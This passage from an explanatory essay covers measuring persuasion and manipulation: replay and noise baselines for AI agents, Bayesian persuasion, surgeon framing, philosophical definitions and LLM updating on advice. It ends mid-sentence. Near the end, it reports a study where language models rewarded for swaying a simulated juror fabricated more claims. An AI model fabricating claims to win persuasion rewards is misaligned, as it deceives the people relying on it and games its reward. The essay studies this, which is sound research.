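So 42 percent of paired runs disagree when nothing has changed. If a message raises the chance of picking A from 30 to 45 percent, a run with the message and a run without it disagree in 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 48 percent of pairs. An experimenter who runs each condition once and counts the flips should compare that 48 percent with 42 percent, not with zero.

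The difference between the two rates is more informative than the number of flips. With 100 runs in each condition, its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.068

The 15-point rise is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, which is moderate evidence. The evidence is weaker if the experimenter tried several messages and reported only the one that worked.

An agent's overall rate of picking A doesn't show how often it would choose differently if given the same order again. An agent that always picks A for 30 of its 100 orders, and never for the other 70, has a rate of 30 percent but would repeat every choice. Distinguishing it from an agent with the same rate whose choices vary requires running each order more than once.

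Comparing an edit's effect with the variation between repeated runs is still not enough. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each version of the MedPerturb questions and tested whether the edits changed answers by more than this sampling noise. They did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase on any metric. The two tests use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. Even so, an experimenter who measured only the randomness of the output could easily mistake a general sensitivity to wording for a response to the message.

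### Replaying an agent

An engineer who can restore a software agent's saved state can run the same order hundreds of times with the message and hundreds without it. This measures the agent's choice probability for that order under both conditions, which human experiments rarely do for any one person. Repeating the runs with other orders shows where the message works.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to explain odd behaviour in language models. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two misleading parameters, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With 30 runs per condition, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 points, so they set wide thresholds. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points,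 and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. By that standard, the supplier's 15-point message would count as not changing the behaviour. They also filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

Exact replay is harder for an agent that acts in the world. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, points out that a written log can't restore hidden state, undo an irreversible action or return an outside service to its earlier state. If the supplier's website changes its prices between two runs, a difference in the agent's choices could come from the prices rather than the message. Replaying the original run unedited helps check for such differences. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, a system that restores an agent's state and compares each altered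 action with a placebo in which the agent repeats the original action.

Runs of the same prompt can differ even at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always takes its most probable token instead of drawing one at random. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The texts differed because the server handled requests in batches of varying size, which slightly altered the calculations. With software that made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

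In agents that take several steps, ordinary variation can also make an irrelevant step look decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) looks for the cause of a failure by redrawing one step of a run and measuring how far the outcomes shift, but the shift may come from later steps that were also free to turn out differently. Mahale shows this with an artificial agent. One step fetches a record, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later action copies the record nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. The final score is the average of the record and the action, so a run where both are 1 scores 1. If an irrelevant step before the record is redrawn in that run and everything after it runs afresh, the agent fetches a new record at random and the average score falls to 0.5. Redrawing the record itself has exactly the same effect.

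The natural remedy is to reuse the original run's random draws for all later steps, which gives the irrelevant step an effect of exactly zero and keeps the record's effect at −0.5. But this can also mislead when the action is the opposite of the record, which happens in one run in ten. Changing the record from 1 to 0 then changes the action from 0 to 1, and the score stays at 0.5. The record's measured effect is zero, even though it determined both halves of the score. So a message may still have influenced the agent along the way even if removing it in a replay of a single run doesn't change the outcome.

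### Holding the noise fixed

Repeated runs don't show whether the agent would have picked A anyway on the particular run that led to a complaint. Several methods address this question by keeping the random draws the same and changing only the influence.

One common version uses the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampler adds a separate random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. An engineer can save those numbers, remove the message, let the model recalculate its scores, and add the same numbers to see which token the sampler picks now.

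*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares two models using shared random numbers, so that neither gets luckier draws. This changes how their answers are paired, but not how often each model gives each answer. The paper proves that if there are two possible answers, and the models pick one of them with probabilities p and a larger p′, all disagreements between paired runs go in the same direction and make up p′ − p of the pairs. The same reasoning applies to one model with and without a message. With separate random numbers, the purchasing agent's two runs disagree in 48 percent of pairs. Only the run with the message picks A in 31.5 percent of pairs, and only the run without it does in 16.5 percent. With shared random numbers, the runs disagree in 15 percent of pairs, and in all of these only the run with the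 message picks A.

This makes the average effect easier to measure. With 100 pairs of runs, the standard error falls from 0.068 to 0.036, so the 15-point difference is now about 4.2 standard errors. In their experiments, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. For a one-word choice, an engineer with access to the model's probabilities could read the 30 and 45 percent directly.

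*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to work backwards from a text when nobody saved the random numbers used to generate it. At each position, the algorithm draws random numbers that would have produced the observed token. It then reuses them to generate text from an altered version of the model. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, so the method gives a range of possible alternatives, each with its own probability.

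Suppose the agent picked A on a run with the message. A fresh run without the message would pick A 30 percent of the time. Under the Gumbel method, the probability that this run would have picked A without the message is 0.30 / 0.45, or 67 percent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such methods always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared.

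They do so because of a property called counterfactual stability. As *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, a token that was drawn originally is drawn again unless its chance has fallen relative to the others. With two options, this builds the monotonicity assumption from the persuasion-rate calculations into the sampler, so the persuasion rate is its lowest possible value, 21 percent.

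A different sampler could produce the same choice probabilities and the opposite verdict. For example, each run might draw a number between 0 and 1 and, without the message, pick A if the number is below 0.30. With the message, one program picks A if the number is below 0.45, and another picks A if it is above 0.55. Both programs pick A in 30 percent of runs without the message and 45 percent with it. But of the runs that pick A with the message, two-thirds would have picked it anyway under the first program and none under the second. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that, in general, two mechanisms can agree on the results of every possible intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a single case.

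An engineer who has the agent's code and saved random numbers can find out what the agent would have done without the message. But the answer depends partly on how a programmer chose to turn random numbers into words, which has nothing to do with the message or how the agent weighed it. That seems a poor basis for deciding whether someone manipulated the agent on a given run. The choice probabilities alone imply that the message made the difference in at least a third, and possibly all, of the runs where the agent received it and picked A.

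The method also becomes less informative as texts get longer. Once one token differs, the model computes later tokens from different text, so the two versions diverge further. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then regenerated 75 sentences with the original noise. The new versions often changed details unrelated to the city, and 45 percent still mentioned Paris. Fixing the noise does not remove the effect of wording, so an experimenter who shares random numbers between runs still needs a paraphrase for comparison.

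### People who answer the same question twice

People also give different answers to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in each session with the order of the features and patients shuffled.

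On average, people departed from their own most frequent answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. The purchasing agent that picks A 30 percent of the time would score 30 percent on this measure, not 42, because the study compares each answer with the person's usual one rather than with another single answer. Because of this variation, a before-and-after experiment on persuasion would record many changed answers even if its message had no effect, so it needs a control group that answers twice without seeing the message.

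Some of these changes may come from careful thought. Answers were less stable when the comparison was harder, when a person weighed more features and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But noise could explain at least the effect of difficulty, because a small lapse of attention is most likely to change an answer when the two patients seem almost equally deserving.

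The order of a person's answers is more informative than their instability score. Someone who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times has the same score as someone who alternates between them, but only the first looks like a person who has changed their mind. It also helps to ask each question twice in a session, because if people's answers differ as often within a session as between sessions, there is little sign of a lasting change.

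To check whether a person's changes were consistent with each other, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple decision model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well the models agreed. Agreement declined slightly as the time between sessions grew. Of the 404 people, 55 gave relatively unstable answers while their decision models stayed fairly stable, as would be expected of people with settled priorities facing close choices. Another 153 had unstable answers and unstable models, and the weights they gave to different features shifted considerably between sessions. They may have been rethinking their priorities or answering carelessly.

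Many participants, including most of those with stable answers, came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right for an individual, even over several sessions, and recommend also collecting people's reasons. If someone stops taking a patient's past drinking into account and explains that illness shouldn't be a punishment, that is some evidence of a considered change. But the explanation could still be a rationalisation, or an argument picked up from someone who wanted a particular patient to get the kidney.

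## The prosecutor and the surgeon: true information chosen to steer

Someone who wants a particular patient to get a kidney can influence the decision without lying, by choosing which facts to look into or how to word them. Economists have worked out how far a prosecutor can sway a perfectly rational judge by choosing which investigation to run. Philosophers discuss a surgeon who tells a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation instead of saying that 10 percent die. Neither says anything false, and people disagree about whether either is manipulating anyone.

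### An investigation built to convict

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether a person can profit from informing someone who is rational and knows he is doing so with "the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". In their example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She and the prosecutor both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. She considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

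The prosecutor reports everything the investigation finds, as the law requires. But he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what the prosecutor decided and why.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30 percent is below her threshold of 50. With one that reveals the whole truth, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does better with tests that always incriminate the guilty and sometimes incriminate the innocent too. If x is the share of innocent defendants they incriminate, the false-alarm rate, then Bayes' rule gives the probability of guilt after an incriminating result:

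0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

If a test's false-alarm rate is x, the probability that a defendant it incriminates is guilty is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x). This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so the highest false-alarm rate the judge will tolerate is 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, a test with that rate incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 3/7 of the 70 who are innocent, which is another 30. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, and she convicts them all. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two verdicts look equally good, but the result barely changes without this assumption. If she required a 51 percent probability of guilt, the prosecutor would cut the false-alarm rate to 41 percent and still get 59 convictions.

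*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the trick as pooling innocent defendants with guilty ones, while keeping enough guilty people in the pool that the judge still wants to convict. No honest investigation could produce more convictions, because a Bayesian judge's belief, averaged over all possible results, must equal the belief she started with. Here she is 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, so her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since she convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 50 percent, an average of 30 percent can support convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent of cases.

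So the judge's average belief in guilt is 30 percent both before and after the investigation. A researcher who measured only that average would find no effect, although convictions had risen from none to 60 in 100. The prosecutor gains because verdicts depend on a threshold. The judge would acquit at 30 percent or at zero, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the tests completely clear 40 defendants. Clearing them allows her belief in the guilt of the others to reach 50 percent. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to her belief, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated.

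The prosecutor's gain depends on the standard of proof. A judge who required 90 percent confidence would convict only if the evidence wrongly implicated at most 1 in 21 innocent defendants. The prosecutor could then get about 33 convictions in 100 cases, just 3 more than if the judge always knew who was guilty.

### Sixty points or thirty

With the original threshold of 50 percent, 100 defendants fare as follows:

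| Result | No evidence | Prosecutor's investigation | Full disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

Compared with no evidence, the investigation raises the conviction rate by 60 points. Half of the extra convictions are correct, so the prosecutor can say he helped the judge catch 30 criminals she would have released. Compared with full disclosure, it raises the rate by 30 points, and all of the extra convictions are of innocent people. The persuasion rate is 60 percent by the first comparison. By the second, it is 30/70, or 43 percent, which is also the false-alarm rate.

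The prosecutor's evidence gets 30 criminals convicted, but the bottom row of the table shows that it doesn't increase the judge's number of correct verdicts. She reaches 70 with the evidence and would have reached 70 without it. The evidence replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, so by her own standard the investigation was worthless to her.

To call the effect manipulation, a critic has to argue that full disclosure is the right comparison, presumably because a prosecutor owes the court the best evidence available. Counting convictions can't establish that duty. It is also unclear what full disclosure would mean in practice. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the truth as whatever the most informative available investigation would show, so the prosecutor chooses how much of it to obscure. In a real case, that investigation might be prohibitively expensive, and nobody would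 know what it would have found. An ordinary independent investigator might be a more practical comparison. If that investigator caught all the guilty and incriminated 10 percent of the innocent, there would be 37 convictions, and the prosecutor's design would add 23.

A duty to hand over evidence doesn't solve the problem. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor complies fully. He has nothing to hand over about the 30 innocent people he incriminates, because he chose tests that would not clear them. Once a test has incriminated someone, he also doesn't want to look further, since more evidence could only lose him the conviction. The ruling would constrain him more if an unexpected witness came forward.

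The same design problem arises outside the courts. Tobacco companies commission studies of the health effects of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. A school can choose coarse grades that put strong and average students in the same band.

An outsider who sees only the verdicts can't tell how the evidence was designed. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a court that convicts 40 percent of defendants. If a zealous prosecutor had designed every investigation, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted would be guilty, or 20 percent of all defendants. If the evidence had instead been designed to keep convictions as low as possible, everyone convicted and half of those acquitted would be guilty, or 70 percent of all defendants. The conviction rate is consistent with both cases and with anything in between.

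### Ninety survive, ten die

The judge changes her verdicts because the evidence changes her beliefs, but this doesn't seem true of the surgeon's patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. Suppose that 75 in 100 patients agree when told the survival rate, and 60 when told the death rate. Anyone who knows that 90 percent survive can work out that 10 percent die, so swapping one sentence for the other adds no evidence about the operation. The 15-point difference therefore doesn't look like updating on evidence.

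It isn't clear which wording steered the patients. "Survive" may have reassured 15 people who would otherwise have refused, or "die" may have frightened off 15 who would have agreed. The surgeon can't compare either wording with saying nothing, because patients need to know the risk before consenting. But the surgeon could give a third group both figures, in random order. If 66 of them agreed, the survival wording would add 9 points to that baseline and the mortality wording would subtract 6.

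Some people defend the surgeon by arguing that every description favours one option or the other. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, just as a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so they see nothing manipulative in choosing deliberately. The Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

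A better defence is that the surgeon's choice between the two sentences can be evidence of what the surgeon thinks, even though the sentences are equivalent as descriptions of the operation. Suppose surgeons who favour an operation quote the survival rate in 80 percent of consultations, and surgeons with doubts quote it in 40 percent. A patient who began with even odds that the surgeon was in favour should put them at two to one, or 67 percent, after hearing the survival rate. If the patient respects the surgeon's judgement, this is a good reason to agree.

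This defence works only if the choice of wording depends on the surgeon's opinion. If the hospital prints the survival rate on every consent form, patients read the same words whether their surgeon is doubtful or keen, and a patient who knows this should infer nothing about the surgeon's opinion from them. A dishonest surgeon who has doubts but wants to keep the operating theatre busy can also exploit the inference, by truthfully quoting the survival rate and letting the patient wrongly conclude that the surgeon recommends the operation.

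Survey experimenters run into this problem whenever they vary a description. They need information equivalence, meaning that people in every condition hold the same background beliefs about everything except the feature under study. If patients who hear "survive" also come to believe that the surgeon recommends the operation, or has an unusually good record, the two groups differ in more than the wording they heard. Swapping "he" for "she" in the medical questions raised the same problem.

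An experimenter can check whether patients infer the surgeon's opinion from the wording by asking both groups what they think the surgeon recommends, or by telling every patient that a coin toss decided the wording. If the gap shrank from 15 points to 4 after they heard about the coin toss, about 11 points would have come from inferences about the surgeon. That figure would be rough, because some patients may not believe there was a coin toss, and mentioning it draws attention to the wording.

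A study of whether wording can move patients without giving them a reason needs information equivalence, so it has to rule out anything patients infer from the wording. A hospital that wants to know how many more patients will agree if its surgeons talk about survival doesn't need that equivalence. It should leave those inferences in, because real patients will make them.

### What would make either of them a manipulator

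Philosophers disagree about both cases, largely because they define manipulation by different features. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The surgeon's patient hears every word but probably doesn't notice that other words would have produced a different answer, and the Encyclopedia counts framing among the cases this definition handles well. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows everything about the investigation, so by this definition the prosecutor does not manipulate her. A real judge who saw the laboratory report but never learned which tests the prosecutor had chosen to skip might well be a victim of hidden influence.

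Much manipulation happens in plain sight, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. People notice when someone nags or guilt-trips them. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding that either. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds that people have no general duty to announce their intentions, so keeping quiet about them often isn't deceptive.

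Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. These ideals also cover attention, so dwelling on something that hardly matters to the decision is a fault. In 2025 he described manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. This definition includes pressure, because a person who gives in to nagging acts against their own better judgement.

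The judge makes no mistake, because her confidence in each defendant's guilt is exactly what the evidence supports and she acts on it correctly. So by Noggle's standard the prosecutor has not manipulated her, even though 30 innocent people are convicted. Checking her change of belief against Bayes' rule would give the same result.

If the wording alone changes the patient's mind, the patient may well be making a mistake. But perhaps the word "die" makes people overrate a 10 percent risk, in which case a surgeon who talks about survival is preventing a mistake. Noggle would ask whether the surgeon is trying to improve or degrade the patient's decision, judged by the surgeon's own view of a good decision. Others, such as Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard. A surgeon who sincerely but wrongly believes that survival rates give the clearer picture could be manipulating the patient by Hanna's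 standard but not by Noggle's.

Cohen doubts that manipulation requires any fault in the target. In one of his examples, a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. The father believes in giving to the needy and wants to set his children an example, so he gives. He acts on his own values, with no false belief or misplaced emotion, but Cohen still thinks the beggar manipulated him. Like the prosecutor, the beggar succeeds by arranging what his target has in mind when he decides.

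In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method, not by the target's state of mind. Manipulators don't choose a method for its power to reveal reasons to the target. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this indifference, and stresses that a manipulator may plan very carefully and even use excellent arguments. One of his examples is a politician who cares nothing for the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because good arguments happen to win votes. Klenk counts these voters as manipulated even though they reason well and reach a sound conclusion.

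Kamenica and Gentzkow's model shows that the prosecutor is indifferent in this way. He benefits from evidence only if the judge would otherwise acquit. If 60 percent of defendants were guilty, she would convict everyone by default, and he would gain nothing by investigating. A prosecutor who wanted to show the judge what reasons she had would investigate in both situations. Klenk would not object to the surgeon talking about survival because patients understand that figure better. But if the surgeon uses it because it gets more signatures, the surgeon is manipulating patients, even those who badly need the operation.

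This definition covers many people, including any advocate who picks arguments for their effect on the jury. Klenk acknowledges that it risks being too broad, and says that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work. He also treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question, which he thinks depends on whether the setting calls for honest persuasion. He doesn't require influencers to care about their targets' goals. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine isn't manipulating passers-by just because he doesn't care about their health.

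Another account, from political theory, sets two conditions for influence to be free of manipulation. The influencer must regard the reasons they offer as suitable for the conclusion, even if they aren't decisive. The influencer must also intend to give true and relevant information, and not hide anything relevant about their own intentions. Influence without stated reasons, such as moving the salad to eye level, usually fails on honesty. A hypothetical disclosure test is used to judge how bad the failure is, by imagining the influencer telling the target exactly what they did and why. The manipulation is worse the more this would embarrass the influencer and the more the target would resent hearing it.

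The prosecutor would have to say that he chose tests that incriminate three of every seven innocent defendants, because the judge would stop convicting if they incriminated any more. Saying this would be embarrassing, but the judge already knows it all, so the prosecutor meets the honesty condition. He meets the other condition if he himself thinks a 50 percent chance of guilt is enough to convict someone. If he doesn't think so, he fails it, because he is offering her a reason he rejects.

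To explain the choice of words, the surgeon would have to say that patients who hear about deaths refuse more often, and that this patient ought to have the operation. Many surgeons could say that without embarrassment, and many patients wouldn't mind. This is a mild case because the surgeon does think a 90 percent survival rate is a good reason to go ahead, and is at fault only for not mentioning the choice of words. A surgeon who earned a fee for each operation would find the explanation harder to give.

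In books published in 2025, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Cohen disagree about whether a mild case of manipulation needs a justification. Sunstein's *Manipulation* aims to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards. He allows that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient who faces serious health risks, but he regards manipulation as presumptively wrong, so the doctor would need a justification. Cohen rejects that presumption in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that none of the features that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He adds that people constantly use manipulation to ease awkwardness and help each other cooperate. On his view, the surgeon needs a justification only if this particular choice of words did something objectionable.

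They also disagree about definitions. Sunstein doubts that a single definition can cover every case, but he offers working definitions of important kinds of manipulation and wants the law to recognise a right against some of them. He earlier defined influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By that definition, the prosecutor would not be manipulative, because the judge deliberates flawlessly, and the surgeon's case would be unclear. Cohen objects that the word "sufficiently" leaves the whole question to social convention.

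In a later chapter, also called *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) instead lists ten criteria, none of them necessary. The prosecutor acts for his own benefit and uses the judge as a pawn in his plan, but he is open about it and exploits no psychological weakness. The surgeon exploits a weakness without saying so, but perhaps for the patient's sake. Each meets some of the criteria, and Cohen relies on perception to determine which combinations amount to manipulation. This may well describe how people use the word, but it gives an experimenter very little to measure.

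### Would the choice survive disclosure?

Part of the disclosure test, which began as a thought experiment, can be run as a real experiment. The experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups, exposes both to the influence, and also gives one group a plain description of the method. If the two groups make similar choices, the influence didn't depend on hiding how it worked.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor passes the counterfactual comparison because the judge already knows how the tests work. The highest false-alarm rate that would pass is 3/7, since a judge who knew the rate was any higher would stop convicting. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly believes the tests never incriminate an innocent person. The prosecutor could then use tests that incriminate everybody, and the judge would convict all 100 defendants. If someone told her how the tests worked, she would convict none.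 Disclosing the method therefore exposes a prosecutor who relies on the judge's ignorance of it, but the experimenter must also disclose the missing facts to reveal that the open prosecutor gets 30 innocent people convicted.

Salespeople often act like the prosecutor who relies on ignorance. Sunstein describes a seller who tells a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need many in the next six months. He counts this as deception even though the seller hasn't lied. A buyer who learned how the seller had chosen that fact would start asking what repairs the house will need soon.

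Suppose 75 in 100 of the surgeon's patients agree to the operation when they hear only about survival, and 67 in 100 agree when they also hear why the surgeon put it that way. Then at least 8 in 100 agree only if they don't know the reason for the wording. But the explanation also tells patients that the surgeon recommends the operation, which could raise agreement and hide part of the drop. To avoid this, the experimenter could tell every patient about the recommendation and explain the choice of wording to only half of them.

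People may also react to the disclosure itself. Cohen imagines Rachel, who compulsively does the opposite of whatever her friend Michael does. Michael gives her excellent career advice and hides that he plans to follow it himself. If he told her, she would reject the advice, though it would be just as good. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the original choice was bad.

Showing that a choice would survive disclosure doesn't prove it was a good one, either. A patient can know that the word "die" is frightening and still be frightened by it. The reasons can also be good when the motive is terrible. Cohen discusses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God didn't exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments against God's existence, and Jacques takes his own life.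 Learning about the inheritance would not have made the arguments any weaker, so Jacques's choice might well have survived disclosure. But James presumably didn't think the arguments were a good reason for Jacques to die, so he fails the condition on suitable reasons.

An experimenter can study hidden influence by finding out what people noticed and whether their choices change once they know more. Hanna's objective version of a faulty state of mind can also be tested, for instance by comparing patients who heard one figure with patients who heard both, although someone still has to decide which choice is mistaken. But Klenk's indifference, Noggle's own standard and the two conditions from political theory all depend on what the influencer was thinking. A surgeon who believes in the operation and one who only wants to keep the operating theatre busy can say the same sentence to the same patients,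 and 75 in 100 will agree in both cases.

Evidence about aims has to come from the influencer, and leaked memos and court testimony sometimes supply it. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. An experiment can also test the influencer's choices. A researcher could tell surgeons that patients understand mortality figures better, then tell some of them that patients agree to fewer operations after hearing these figures and others that patients agree just as often. Surgeons who switch to mortality figures only when told that patients will agree just as often show that they care more about getting agreement than about patients' understanding.

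Software makes such experiments easier, though definitions of manipulation by AI often refer to a system's incentives instead of its aims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play the prosecutor in historical trials and rewarded them almost entirely for raising a simulated juror's belief in guilt. After training, the models fabricated more than four times as many claims per trial. Misrepresentation and logical argument were both associated with larger shifts in belief, so the researchers could not use the size of the shift to tell honest persuasion from dishonest. They had another model check the prosecutor's statements against a fixed list of evidence.

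## A language model that gets advice: comparing its change of mind with Bayes' rule

Wei and colleagues' simulated juror may have changed its mind too much or by the right amount. Telling which requires knowing how strong each of the prosecutor's statements was as evidence. Experimenters can set the strength of evidence in advance by asking a language model a factual question, giving it advice from a source whose accuracy they state, and asking again. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence the model should end up with, which they can compare with its actual confidence.

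### From 80 percent to 63, or to 31

Suppose a model chooses B on a question with two options and is 80 percent sure. An adviser who is right 70 percent of the time chooses A. If the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then in 100 questions where the model is this sure, the model is right and the adviser wrong 24 times (80 × 0.3), and the adviser is right and the model wrong 14 times (20 × 0.7). The model is right in 24 of their 38 disagreements, or 63 percent, so it should lower its confidence from 80 to 63 percent and keep its answer. If the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, the model is right in 8 disagreements and the adviser in 18, so the model's confidence in B should fall to 31 percent and it should switch to A.

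If c is the model's confidence and r is the adviser's accuracy,

confidence after disagreement = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

This probability falls below 50 percent exactly when the adviser's accuracy, r, is greater than the model's confidence, c, so the model should switch answers only then. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so that advice should not change the model's confidence.

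Under Bayes' rule, agreement from an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time should raise the model's confidence from 80 to 90 percent. Disagreement should lower it by more than 10 points, so a larger response to disagreement isn't in itself a sign of overreaction.

### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Each question named a city and gave two possible latitudes. After the model answered, a second prompt described another language model as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent accurate. The experimenters invented this adviser and made its answer agree with the model's, contradict it or read "xx", which conveyed nothing. They also either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They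 tested the model on 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

People remember their answers, so it is hard to tell whether someone keeps an answer because the evidence supports it or because they have already given it. With a language model, an experimenter can record the first answer and confidence, then remove the answer from the prompt before asking again. If the model gets no advice either, it has no new evidence, so any change comes from chance or the altered prompt. This condition measures ordinary variation, as the paraphrases of the medical questions did.

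The reported averages imply that Gemma changed its answer about 12 percent of the time in that condition. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer 85 percent of the time. When Gemma could see its first answer, it changed its answer only 39 percent of the time if the adviser disagreed, and never without disagreement.

Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points. Under Bayes' rule, it should not have risen, because the answer came from the same model and contained no new information about the city. To check whether Gemma was just copying what it saw, Kumaran and colleagues gave it a simpler task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched away from the displayed answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the displayed answer was correct, so it was still processing the question.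 In another test, they told Gemma that the displayed latitude had come from a different model. The effect disappeared, which suggests that Gemma favours an answer because it is its own.

### How much too far?

To apply Bayes' rule, the experimenters needed a reliable measure of the model's confidence. They started from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "a" and "b", which were too extreme. On 40,000 separate questions, confidence matched accuracy best when they divided the underlying scores by 3.3. With two options, this turns a raw probability of 99 percent into 80 percent.

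They then divided each actual change in confidence by the change Bayes' rule required. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice 1.1 times as much. If an 80 percent model overreacted this much to opposing advice from the 70 percent adviser, its confidence would fall to about 37 percent instead of 63, and it would switch to the answer of a less accurate source.

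The ratio exaggerates small errors when the required change is tiny. A model that is 99 percent sure should lose only half a percentage point when an adviser with 60 percent accuracy disagrees, so losing five points gives a ratio of ten. For an adviser with 50 percent accuracy, the required change is zero and the ratio is undefined. Subtracting the required confidence from the actual confidence avoids these problems and still shows a large effect. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its hidden first answer was on average 30 points lower than Bayes' rule requires.

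The confidence level at which Gemma switched half the time gives another comparison:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching point under Bayes' rule | Gemma's switching point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser no more accurate than a coin toss influenced the model as much as Bayes' rule would justify for an adviser with 77 percent accuracy. An adviser with 70 percent accuracy had as much influence as one who is almost always right should have.

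The ratio for opposing advice was 3.40 in the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is harder to interpret because its confidence was already 15 points too low with no advice. After opposing advice it was 31 points too low, so disagreement accounts for only about half of the shortfall. Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost exactly right with no advice.

When Gemma 3 27B could see its first answer, its confidence after opposing advice was on average within a point of the value given by Bayes' rule. The model favored its own answer and overreacted to criticism, and these two large errors cancelled out. An experimenter who ran only this condition could have concluded that the model updated almost perfectly.

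Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for the overreaction. They model the odds of one answer against another as

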